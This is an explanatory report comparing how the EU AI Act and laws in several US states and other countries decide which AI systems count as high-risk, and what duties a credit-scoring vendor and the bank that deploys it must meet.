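Most of the systems that worry civil-rights groups are not parts of regulated products. For these, Annex III names eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private services and essential public services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
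- the administration of justice and democratic processes

A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if it matches a specific use on the list. In insurance, for example, the list covers systems that assess risks or set prices for life and health policies, but not for car or home policies. At work, it covers software that assigns tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits. It therefore includes a delivery platform that withholds delivery slots from couriers who often decline jobs, but not one that gives each order to the nearest courier.

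Classification depends on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. Under the draft guidelines, having a person make the final decision does not affect whether a system matches a listed use. Companies often point to this human role, as Workday does in the Mobley case. The European Commission reasons that human oversight is itself one of the duties for high-risk systems, so a provider cannot use it to avoid the high-risk classification.

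A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by dividing a system into parts. If one module extracts skills from CVs, another compares them with the job description and a third produces a shortlist, the Commission assesses them together. Otherwise, a provider could describe almost any hiring tool as a series of small clerical steps. The Commission treats AI agents that coordinate their actions the same way.

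### The four exceptions

A system with a use listed in Annex III can still be exempt from the high-risk classification if it performs one of four kinds of task that legislators thought would not materially influence a decision. The examples here come from the draft guidelines.

| Exception | Example that qualifies | Example that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" for the person deciding |
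| Improving finished human work | Polishing the language of a manager's completed promotion review | Replacing a person's decision with a substantially different one |
| Detecting deviations from past decisions | Finding inconsistencies in a teacher's past grading | Working out criteria from past decisions and proposing a new outcome |
| Preparatory task | Showing a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide a particular claim |

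A system needs to meet only one of the exceptions to be exempt, and its provider does not have to show separately that it is safe. The exceptions depend on the system's task, so proving that a CV-ranking tool is accurate and fair does not exempt it. They apply only to the uses in Annex III, so the maker of an AI safety component for a lift cannot rely on them.

The Commission wants authorities to read the exceptions narrowly, but some of its examples are generous. It would exempt a system that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits, as long as the official reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. A summary that leaves out a symptom could change the outcome, and a busy official may read nothing else. The Commission allows human involvement to count as evidence that a task is only procedural or preparatory, but here the exemption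 depends on what the official does after the sale, which the provider can request in its instructions but cannot control.

A system that profiles people cannot qualify for any of the exceptions. The AI Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data-protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, finances, health, reliability or behaviour. The exceptions are for systems that leave the judgement to someone else, and profiling is itself a judgement about a person. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling if nobody uses the groups to predict or conclude anything about them.

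A system can lose the exemption by profiling people other than those it was built to help select. The guidelines give the example of a tool that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions and, in doing so, evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The tool could otherwise be exempt because it detects deviations, but it isn't because it profiles the recruiters. A similar tool that audits past decisions using anonymised data is exempt.

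### What a provider must record

A provider that relies on an exception avoids all the duties for high-risk systems, and so do its customers. But the provider must write down its reasoning before the system goes on sale. Under the draft guidelines, this record should describe the system's intended purpose and explain why the system matches a use in Annex III, which exception applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. National authorities can ask to see the record.

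The provider must also enter the system in the public EU register. The entry must identify the provider and the system, describe the intended purpose and name the exception. The 2026 amendment dropped the summary of reasons and the list of countries where the system is available. A journalist or a rejected applicant can therefore find out that a company claims its tool is merely preparatory, but not why, because the company has to give its reasons only to an authority that asks for them.

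This makes the exceptions depend heavily on the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products already on sale. They can re-examine a classification, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid them. But with the reasons removed from the register, they will have less information for choosing which of the many entries to examine. The removal saves providers little, since they must still write the full assessment.

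### Assistants that can do almost anything

Article 6 works best for software with a single use. A general-purpose assistant can draft letters, summarise reports and rank applicants, so its classification depends on how the provider presents it. If the advertising, instructions and contracts describe it as suitable for all kinds of work and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. The assistant would then be classified as high-risk.

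Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or sales pitch promote them. The provider has to state the limits clearly, concretely and consistently across all its materials.

Without this approach, a company could avoid the rules by not mentioning hiring in its marketing, even if half its customers used its assistant for hiring. But the approach stretches the text of the Act, which defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider *specifies* and treats foreseeable misuse separately. The Commission in effect infers a purpose from what the provider failed to exclude. Almost any capable assistant can rank CVs or assess borrowers and asylum claims, so a provider that writes nothing specific could face the rules for several areas at once. The Court of Justice may not accept the Commission's approach.

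Cautious providers will probably respond by excluding high-risk uses everywhere, which shifts the burden to their customers. A deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. For example, an employer that sets up an assistant to shortlist applicants, against the provider's clear instructions, would have to meet duties designed for the company that built the software, probably without knowing much about how the underlying model was trained.

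### Four systems put to the test

The following four are all AI systems. None is a product under Annex I or a safety component of one, so their classification depends on Annex III and the exceptions.

| System | Use in Annex III? | Exception? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-ranking tool | Yes, recruitment | No, it evaluates and profiles applicants | High-risk |
| Interview scheduler | Yes, on the Commission's reading | Yes, narrow procedural task | Exempt, but the provider must register it |
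| Consumer credit scorer | Yes, creditworthiness | No, it profiles borrowers | High-risk |
| General assistant sold to employers | Depends on how the provider presents it | Not if its purpose includes evaluating applicants or staff | High-risk unless the provider consistently excludes such uses |

The CV-ranking tool is the easiest to classify. The European Commission says that software that scores applicants or sorts them into categories such as "high fit" and "low fit" is high-risk, even though recruiters may override it. On this reading, Workday's Candidate Skills Match, which uses a similar scale, would be high-risk in the EU, regardless of who an American court holds responsible for the rejections.

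The interview scheduler matches calendars, sends reminders and passes on requests for a sign-language interpreter. The Commission considers these tasks purely logistical. If the scheduler offered the earliest slots to the applicants that another program ranked highest, it would probably become part of a larger high-risk system, because its output would give some applicants an advantage.

It is less obvious why a scheduler counts as recruitment at all, since the Commission itself says it contributes nothing to the choice of candidate. The classification matters because providers must document and register a system that falls under Annex III but is exempt, and have no such duty for a system outside Annex III. The draft treats software that sends applicants a personalised email confirming receipt as exempt. It places software that scans job advertisements for discriminatory wording outside Annex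 III, although the wording of an advertisement seems more likely than a confirmation email to affect who gets the job.

A credit-scoring system is high-risk if it helps decide whether someone gets a mortgage or an ordinary consumer loan, even if a credit agency produces the score and a bank or landlord uses it. The category excludes systems that assess companies or the owners who back their loans. Because Annex III refers to *essential* services, the Commission also excludes credit for travel, premium credit cards and borrowing to trade securities. A system sold for both mortgages and holiday loans is still high-risk.

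Fraud detection is also excluded. A system whose main purpose is to spot forged payslips is not high-risk, even if its output is later used in the credit assessment. If such a system wrongly flags honest applicants, they may lose the loan, just as they might with a low credit score.

Two providers could sell the same assistant software and have it classified differently because of how they present it. If one advertises it to personnel departments as help with "everything from job adverts to shortlists", its product is high-risk. The other's product probably is not high-risk if it is sold for drafting and translation, every document states that customers must not use it to assess applicants or staff, and no examples show such use. An employer who uses either product to pick a shortlist exposes applicants to the same danger, but with the second product the employer becomes responsible for the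 duties.

### How often the answer is unclear

In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 business AI systems under the draft Act. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, but it could not classify the other 40%. The true share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. These figures are based on an earlier text, before legislators had settled the exceptions and before the Commission had given any examples.

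*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer, much smaller test. The team built software that reads a system's public documentation, works out its risk level under the amended Act and drafts the requirements it must meet. They ran it on two open-source systems and asked five AI ethics researchers to judge the risk level themselves.

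One system ranks CVs, and all five experts called it high-risk. The other marks out organs and tissues in medical scans and predicts statistics about the patient's body. The software had classed it as high-risk because it might count as biometric categorisation, which means using bodily data to sort people by sensitive characteristics. Three of the experts agreed that it was high-risk, one thought the Act prohibited it, and one could not tell.

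The second result does not show how common such disagreement is, since Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues chose the scan tool because it was contestable. The experts were ethicists rather than lawyers, and they had been rating draft requirements that apply only to high-risk systems, which may have made them more likely to call the tool high-risk. It is still plausible that people agree when a system does exactly what Annex III describes, and disagree when its makers had another purpose and the listed use is a by-product.

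The test also suggests that some of the uncertainty comes from missing information about the systems, which better guidelines would not supply. The software looks for 44 facts that bear on classification, but the documentation contained only six of them for the CV tool and five for the scan tool. Companies that sell systems in the EU will have to write fuller documentation than volunteers do for free software, so commercial products may be easier to classify.

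### Can a fixed list keep up?

A closed list will miss dangerous uses that nobody thought of and catch tools that harm no one. Car insurance is not on the list, even though a biased system could make driving unaffordable for some people. The list does catch the confirmation email, which is harmless. It also catches a CV-ranking tool that is fair, and the provider must bear the same costs as the provider of a biased one.

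The defence of the list is that it can change. Article 112 requires the Commission to review it every year, and Article 7 lets the Commission add uses by delegated act. A new use must fall within one of the eight areas and be at least as dangerous as those already listed. The Commission can also remove uses that no longer pose a significant risk, if this does not lower overall protection, and it can alter the four exceptions. A change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period they can extend to six.

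This answers the objection for uses close to those on the list. The Commission could add car insurance, which plausibly belongs with other essential services, without a new law. It could not add a companion chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm, because that fits none of the eight areas. Adding a ninth area would take new legislation, and the AI Act took three years to get from proposal to adoption.

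The complaint that the rules cover harmless tools is harder to answer. The exceptions remove many of these tools from the high-risk category, but the provider must still write a short document and enter each tool in a register. This is little work for one scheduler but adds up for a firm with dozens of small features. A tool that does evaluate people stays high-risk even if there is strong evidence that it works well. The legislators accepted this drawback so that providers could apply the test before they have any results. A rule that exempted systems shown to be safe would require someone to test them first, which is most of what the high-risk duties demand.

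## Other ways to decide which uses count

The EU starts from the purpose a provider sells a system for. Other governments start from the decision the system affects, a general standard of harm, a points score, or the intent behind the system. Their tests differ most over software that advises a human decision-maker.

A landlord with 5,000 flats might screen applicants with its own software, which turns each applicant's credit record, income and rental history into a score from 0 to 100. A clerk sees the score before deciding. A careful clerk might read the payslips, phone the previous landlord and sometimes overrule the score, while a hurried one accepts everyone above 60 and rejects the rest. In the EU, the tool would be high-risk in both cases if it evaluates creditworthiness, because having a human make the decision does not take a system off the EU's list. Elsewhere, whether the law covers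 the tool can depend on how the clerk uses the score.

### Colorado's two tests

Colorado's repealed 2024 law covered an AI system that made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in one. It defined that term more broadly than the name suggests. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in making the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. Nobody had to show that it did alter the outcome, so the tenant score would have qualified even if the careful clerk had never followed it.

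The Colorado General Assembly's 2026 law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The technology's output must be more than a minor factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* describes this as a higher bar than the old test.

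The statute also excludes some software. A tool used solely to summarise, translate or organise information for human review does not count, and neither does a spreadsheet that needs human analysis and contains no machine learning. A general chatbot is outside the law if its acceptable-use policy forbids using it for consequential decisions and nobody markets, configures or intends it for them. A landlord who set up such a chatbot to rank applicants would probably lose that exclusion. Health care is a covered area, but most of the law does not apply to hospitals and health insurers subject to federal health-privacy law, except when they hire staff.

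The hard part is telling whether a score affected a person's decision. The legislature let the attorney general write presumptions for this, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) put forward two versions in August. Both presumed that a score had mattered if it concerned the applicant, the decision-maker saw it and the decision agreed with it. They differed over how a company could show otherwise:

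- Under Standard 1, a score was a minor factor only if its effect was trifling. It could still count if other factors mattered more.
- Under Standard 2, a score could be a minor factor if independent information played a significantly larger role.

If the careful clerk gives the score a quarter of the weight and the references and payslips the rest, Standard 1 would cover the tool, but Standard 2 probably would not.

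The department chose Standard 2 in its October draft. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, welcomed that choice on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, but objected to the presumption. Crenshaw argued that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation" because it applies to a trained reviewer who reaches the same conclusion as the software on independent grounds. This description is fair, but the landlord can rebut the presumption. An attorney general who had to prove what the clerk read and why the clerk made the decision would rarely succeed, because only the landlord knows these things.

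The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, but they were not yet final in early December. In the passages Staney quotes, the presumption applies as soon as the decision-maker has seen the score, and a decision that goes against the score is evidence for the company. These passages suggest that the decision no longer has to match the score for the presumption to apply. If so, the department removed the wording Crenshaw disliked and made the presumption broader.

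To rebut the presumption, a company needs evidence that the person deciding independently reviewed substantial other information. That person must also have had the time, authority and expertise to do so. The rules give the example of a hiring manager who studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The company can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of that review, but not if the manager simply hired the top name on a ranked list. By the same reasoning, the law probably covers the tenant score when the hurried clerk uses it but not when the careful clerk does.

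Even the careful clerk may have been swayed by the score. Someone who sees a 38 before opening a file may look for reasons to refuse, and the credit record in the file was one of the inputs to that score. The best evidence of independence would be a judgement the clerk recorded before seeing the score. Standard 1 listed this as evidence in August, but Standard 2 did not.

SIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms, asked the state for a further exception, which would recognise that software does not materially influence a decision when it only selects cases for human review. This is reasonable if the reviewer then judges each case afresh. But if the software approves high scorers automatically and sends only low scorers to a clerk, it has already determined who faces extra scrutiny. By contrast, EPIC, a privacy group, told the attorney general that many of the draft rules would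 let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

Under Colorado's test, whether the law covers a decision depends on how the clerk handles that particular file, but the landlord must notify applicants *before* using the tool. A cautious landlord will therefore notify everyone, which is easy because a prominent public notice is enough.

### California's exit for human reviewers

California's rules on automated decisions are part of its privacy law, and businesses must comply with them from 1 January 2027. An early draft from the CPPA, the state's privacy regulator, covered technology that "substantially facilitate[s]" human decisions. Its example was a score that a human reviewer uses as a primary factor, which fits the tenant score.

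The final rules dropped that category. They cover a system only if it replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that the business uses the output to decide "without human involvement". Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* quotes the three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output
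- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision

The careful clerk meets all three, so the rules on automated decisions do not apply to the tenant score. The hurried clerk fails the second, because they analyse only the number. On paper, then, a company cannot avoid the rules by using a nominal reviewer. But California has no presumption like Colorado's, and a landlord who believes that its clerks qualify need not tell applicants about the score. Applicants who do not know about it are unlikely to complain to the regulator.

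California's rules are also narrower in other ways. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they bind only businesses that meet one of three thresholds: roughly $28 million in annual revenue, data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing data. At a rent of $2,000 a month, the landlord with 5,000 flats takes in $120 million a year and is covered, while one with 500 flats takes in $12 million and usually is not. Colorado has no size limit and includes non-profits. California's privacy law also largely exempts consumer reports that federal credit-reporting law already regulates. Many of the scores that landlords buy from screening companies would therefore fall outside the rules, whatever the clerk did.

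The two states also differ on lease terms. California covers only the provision or denial of housing, while Colorado also covers worse terms that are likely to limit access to it. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gives the example of a landlord who charges a tenant two months' rent as a deposit instead of one because software scored the tenant's risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100. In another example, the landlord still owes the tenant an explanation even though an employee reviews the score that sets the deposit.

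Colorado's older privacy act makes finer distinctions about human involvement. It lets people opt out of profiling in decisions on housing, credit, jobs and similar matters. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a company must honour the request if the processing is "solely automated" or "human reviewed", but may refuse if it is "human involved". Processing is "human involved" only if someone meaningfully considers the data or the output and can change the result, so a glance at the output counts only as review.

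### General standards in South Korea, Vietnam and Brazil

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, combines a general standard with a list of sectors. A system is "high-impact" only if it is used in a listed area and may significantly affect or endanger people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. The ten listed areas include energy, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear safety, transport and school assessment, and the government can add more by decree.

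Choosing tenants could plausibly fall under the area that covers evaluations that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan screening, although housing itself is not one of the ten areas.

A company must assess whether a product is high-impact before offering it. If it is unsure, it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to decide. The ministry may consult an expert committee and has 30 days to answer, which it can extend once by another 30. This gives the company an official answer before it spends money on compliance, whereas the EU offers general guidelines. But the ministry sees only the cases that companies bring, and a company that expects an unwelcome answer has little reason to ask.

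In its first months, the law's reach has depended heavily on the ministry's interpretation. When the law took effect, officials said that among services then in use, only highly autonomous vehicles (level 4 and above) clearly qualified as high-impact, because people still made the final decision in most other uses. The statute's definition contains no exception for human review, so the ministry could change this narrow reading without a new law. Under this reading, even review by a hurried clerk might keep the tenant score out of the high-impact category. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

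Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026 and relies even more on a general standard. It divides systems into high, medium and low risk. High-risk systems are those that could significantly harm life, health, legal rights, the public interest or national security. Providers classify their own systems before use and can ask the science ministry for help. The law assigns the prime minister to issue a list of high-risk systems. This list matters a great deal to companies because almost any system that affects someone's legal rights might meet the general definition. Systems already in operation have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance.

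Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies had not voted on it by the end of 2025. The Senate's version has a list of high-risk uses much like the one in the EU's AI Act. Regulators could add uses to the list based on criteria such as the likelihood and severity of harm, so they could respond faster than the EU to a new danger outside the AI Act's eight areas.

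### Canada's points system

Since 2019 the Canadian government has required federal agencies to score the risk of their own systems. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to software that makes administrative decisions or supports the officials who make them, and does not bind private companies. Before using such a system, the agency must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which has roughly a hundred questions. Some questions add points for risk, and others award points for measures that reduce it.

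A private landlord would not have to complete it, so suppose that a federal agency uses the tenant score to allocate housing to its staff. Several questions concern the effects of a decision, with 1 point for the mildest answer and 4 for the most serious. The agency might answer as follows:

| Question | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on rights and freedoms | Moderate | 2 |
| Effect on economic interests | High | 3 |
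| Effect on health and well-being | Moderate | 2 |
| Can the effects be reversed? | With difficulty | 3 |

These answers give 10 points out of a possible 16. The agency adds them to its points for the data, the algorithm, the project and so on, and divides the total by the maximum. The resulting percentage determines the level:

| Level | Share of risk points | Who may make the final decision | Special approval |
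|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | The system or a person | None |
| II | 26–50% | The system or a person | None |
| III | 51–75% | A person | The department's most senior official |
| IV | 76–100% | A person | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

Suppose the agency's risk score is 54%, which is level III. The agency then answers the questions about safeguards, such as consultation, data checks and ways to challenge a decision. If it earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, it may reduce its risk score by 15%, to 45.9% (54 × 0.85), which moves the system down to level II.

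At level II the agency no longer needs a person to make the final decision or its most senior official to approve the system. The discount rewards good preparation, but here it removes two of the strongest safeguards, even though an unfair rejection would hurt an applicant just as much. An agency with a score of 54% therefore has a strong incentive to find a few more points for safeguards, especially since it answers the questions itself.

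Adding up points also lets low scores in some areas offset a high score in another, so a simple system that uses little data could score low overall even if its mistakes could ruin someone. But the agency has to consider how serious and reversible the harm would be, which the EU's list does not require of a provider whose system is on it. Using the system only to assist an official lowers the score somewhat but does not exempt the agency from the assessment.

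### Intent in Texas

Texas legislators first considered a bill much like Colorado's, with duties for high-risk systems, but replaced it in 2025 with one that bans certain purposes. The law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, assigns no risk levels. It forbids anyone to develop or deploy AI with the intent to incite self-harm or crime, discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, or violate constitutional rights. It also bars government agencies from social scoring.

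Under the Texas AI law, the landlord may use the tenant score with either clerk unless someone built or used it with the intent to discriminate. Under the statute, a disparate impact, meaning a worse result for one group, is not enough by itself to prove that intent. If the software rejects twice as many Black applicants as white ones because it weighs old debts heavily, that alone would not violate the law, though the applicants might still have a claim under housing law.

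Supporters of an intent test can point out that honest companies know whether they are complying and don't have to pay for assessments. But few companies set out to discriminate, and those that do seldom write it down. The law also wouldn't cover disparities that nobody intended or noticed, which are the harm advance testing is best at finding. Under this test, a landlord who never measures how the score affects different groups is safer than one who finds a disparity and keeps using the score, since a prosecutor could use that knowledge as evidence of intent.

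### The tenant score under each test

Most of these tests give the same result for both clerks. When the results differ, the landlord's obligations depend on something that happens after the software is in use.

| Test | Careful clerk | Hurried clerk |
|---|---|---|
| EU list of purposes | High-risk if the tool evaluates creditworthiness | Same |
| Colorado, 2024 law (repealed) | Covered | Covered |
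| Colorado, 2026 law | Presumed covered, but the landlord can probably rebut this | Covered |
| California | Not covered | Covered, if the landlord is large enough |
| South Korea | Probably not high-impact | Unclear, and the landlord can ask the ministry |
| Vietnam | Depends on the expected harm and the official list | Same |
| Canada, federal agencies only | Assessment required | Assessment required |
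| Texas | Lawful unless intended to discriminate | Same |

Colorado's 2024 test covered the most systems and imposed demanding duties on them. A landlord whose clerks routinely ignored a tool's score would have needed a risk-management programme and impact assessments, even though the tool barely affected their decisions. A broad test is less wasteful if it triggers only light duties. The lighter duties in the 2026 law were therefore a reason to keep the test broad, but Colorado also narrowed the test.

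California and South Korea are more likely to miss harmful systems, because a score can cause harm even when a conscientious person makes the final decision. If the software wrongly links an applicant to someone else's eviction, a careful clerk may see the eviction in the file and believe it. Human review is most useful against mistakes the reviewer can recognise and much less useful against a pattern across thousands of applicants, such as lower scores for older people, because a clerk sees one file at a time.

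A company can also save a lot of money by exaggerating what its reviewers do. If the landlord receives 10,000 applications a year, spending ten minutes on each takes about 1,670 hours, nearly a full-time job, while spending one minute on each takes 167 hours. Either way, the landlord can say that a person makes every decision, and the two look the same from outside. Colorado's presumption makes exaggeration harder, because the landlord needs evidence of the review. But a company can produce such evidence by having its clerks tick a box marked "I considered other information", so an investigator would have to compare the forms with the time spent and with how often clerks overruled the score.

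New York City's hiring law has a similar gap. Its rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law therefore doesn't cover an employer that weights the score and the interview equally. In a nearly identical example in Colorado's August draft, a tool's score has the same weight as the interviewers' scores, and the employer must disclose the tool to an unsuccessful candidate.

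## What must be done before a high-risk system is used

Suppose a software company builds a model that estimates whether a person will repay a consumer loan, and a bank buys it to help its loan officers decide. The AI Act classes the model as high-risk because it profiles borrowers and evaluates their creditworthiness. Under the Act, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the provider first sells the model after 2 December 2027, both companies have work to finish before the bank uses it on real applicants.

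The vendor has more duties because it controls the design. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the changes marked, shows that legislators postponed these duties but left most of them unchanged.

### The vendor's work

Article 9 requires the vendor to document a risk management system and keep it running throughout the model's life. The vendor first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when a bank uses the model as intended. For example, the model might give recent immigrants low scores because their credit histories are short, or score someone on the debts of another person with the same name. The vendor then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. The estimate must also cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a bank applying a model built for salaried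 workers to people with irregular incomes.

Next the vendor must reduce the risks through the system's design, as far as technically feasible, and add controls for those it cannot eliminate. It must also give the bank information and, where appropriate, training. For applicants with short credit histories, the vendor might change the design by training the model on rent payments as well as past loans. It might add a control that sends their files to a loan officer without a score, and its instructions would warn the bank that the model is weaker for this group.

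The duty covers only risks that the vendor can reasonably reduce through design or information. If the bank sets its cut-off so high that it turns away most young borrowers, the vendor can warn against this but cannot prevent it.

The vendor must test the model before selling it, using measures and thresholds that it chose before the test. A vendor that picks its measure after seeing the results can usually find one on which the model does well. Finally, the vendor must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall.

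Article 10 requires the training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The vendor must also look for biases and gaps in the data. Loan data nearly always have one large gap, because a bank knows whether its borrowers repaid but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. If past loan officers turned away most applicants from one district, the data contain few borrowers from there, and the model may continue to treat the district as risky. The vendor cannot fill this gap completely, but it must identify the gap and work out how to deal with it.

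To find out whether the model treats ethnic minorities worse, the vendor may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU data-protection law normally forbids companies to process. The AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The vendor may use such data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must restrict access to the data, not pass them on, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The 2026 amendment extended this exception to deployers, so the bank can now test the model on its own applicants too. Age and sex are not specially protected in this way, so neither company needs the exception to test for age or sex bias.

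By the time the vendor sells the model, it should have the following:

| Duty | What exists at the end |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | A list of hazards and measures, test results, and a judgement on the remaining risk |
| Data governance (Article 10) | Records of where the data came from, how the vendor prepared them, what biases it looked for and what is missing |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | A file from which an authority can assess whether the model complies |
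| Logging (Article 12) | A working function that records events automatically |
| Instructions (Article 13) | A manual that tells the bank what the model is for, how accurate it is and when it may fail |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Controls that let a loan officer interpret, override and stop the model |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Declared accuracy figures, and protection against errors and attacks |
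| Quality management (Article 17) | Written procedures for design, testing, data and incidents, with named responsibilities |

The manual is the most useful of these to the bank. It must state the accuracy the bank can expect and the circumstances that could lower it. It must also describe the model's performance for particular groups, but only "when appropriate", even though a lender could hardly use the model responsibly without that information. Unlike a developer under Colorado's new law, the EU vendor has to test the model first, so it should have results to report.

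The logs let someone reconstruct a decision later. For most high-risk systems the Act does not list what they must contain, so the vendor has to decide. A sensible log for a loan model would record the input data, the score, the time and the model version. The vendor and the bank must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, but disputes can last longer. Derek Mobley's complaints against Workday go back to 2017, and a company that kept only the minimum could have deleted most of the evidence before he sued. Banks must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires, possibly for longer than six months. The vendor must keep the technical documentation for ten years.

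Article 15 also requires protection against people who try to manipulate the model. Someone might slip false records into the training data or discover which details on an application raise the score. If the model keeps learning after its sale, the vendor has to guard against feedback loops, in which the model's biased decisions become new training data.

For quality management, the vendor needs written procedures for who approves a change, how staff test it and who reports a serious incident. The vendor may scale these procedures to its size, and smaller companies may use a simplified form for the technical documentation. A bank that built its own model could rely largely on the internal controls that financial law already requires, but a software company has to set up its own controls.

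Before selling a high-risk system, the vendor must also complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration that the system complies, attach the CE mark and enter the system in the EU register.

### The bank's work

The bank cannot simply switch the model on, because Article 26 of the EU AI Act gives deployers duties of their own. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a compliance adviser describes deployers who read the long list of provider duties and mistakenly conclude that compliance is "the vendor's job".

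The bank must use the model according to the instructions and assign its oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior employee who needs a manager's permission to reject a score would not qualify. Where the bank controls the model's input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. If the vendor built the model on monthly salaries and the bank enters annual ones, the scores will be wrong even if the vendor tested the model carefully.

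The bank must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. An employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. A public authority must check that the system is in the EU register, and may not use it if it isn't.

Once the model is running, the bank has to monitor it. If the bank has reason to think the model threatens people's health, safety or rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the market surveillance authority. Like other deployers regulated under financial law, the bank can meet the general monitoring duty by following the internal-control rules that already apply to it.

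### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. Everyone who uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must write one. For the other listed uses, except critical infrastructure, which is exempt, only public bodies and private companies that provide public services must do so.

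A city council that buys a CV-ranking tool therefore has to assess its effect on applicants' rights, but a supermarket chain that buys the same tool does not, even if it rejects far more people. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, notes that civil-rights groups and other experts have raised concerns about this limited reach. The private employer still has other duties, but it does not have to write down who might be harmed.

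The bank's assessment must describe:

- how it will use the model in its lending process
- for how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the model is likely to affect
- what specific harm they might suffer, taking the vendor's manual into account
- how its staff will oversee the model
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The bank then sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a questionnaire designed by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the AI Act. It does not have to wait for an answer before using the model. Article 27 sets no level of risk at which the bank must give up its plan, so a bank that reports a serious danger has met this duty and may start using the model unless another rule prevents it. CECU describes the assessment as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements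 beyond the form.

The authority at least receives a written statement of what the bank expected. If the harm later occurs, the bank cannot easily claim that nobody could have foreseen it. But this also gives the bank a reason to keep the statement vague, so the assessment's usefulness will depend on whether authorities send vague ones back.

Many organisations are not ready to write a good risk assessment. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed people who develop, sell and use AI in areas such as asylum, education and employment for *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025). It found that many of those working with high-risk systems do not know how to assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights systematically.

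### Rating the effect on each right

The Commission's research directorate released a method for doing this in May 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that the law professor Alessandro Mantelero prepared it for researchers who apply for EU funding. Banks do not have to follow it, because it is neither official guidance nor the AI Office's questionnaire. But Mantelero designed it to fit the AI Act, and he had already proposed a template for the Article 27 assessment in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024).

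For each right, the assessor rates the likelihood and severity of harm as low, medium, high or very high. Likelihood depends on how probable the harm is and how many people it could reach. Severity depends on how bad the harm would be and how hard it would be to put right.

The bank might fill in its row for the right to non-discrimination as follows, shown here as a column. The harm is that people who recently moved to the country receive low scores even though they would repay. The ratings are invented for illustration.

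| Question | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How probable is the harm? | High | In tests, the model wrongly rejected more people with short credit histories |
| How many people could it reach? | Medium | About a tenth of applicants have short histories |
| **Likelihood** | **High** | |
| How bad would it be? | High | Rejected applicants may have to borrow elsewhere at much higher rates |
| How hard is it to put right? | Medium | The bank can reconsider, but only if someone notices the mistake |
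| **Severity** | **High** | |

The bank would then look for ways to reduce the risk to the right and rate it again. If it decided that officers should judge all short files without a score, it might lower the probability to medium.

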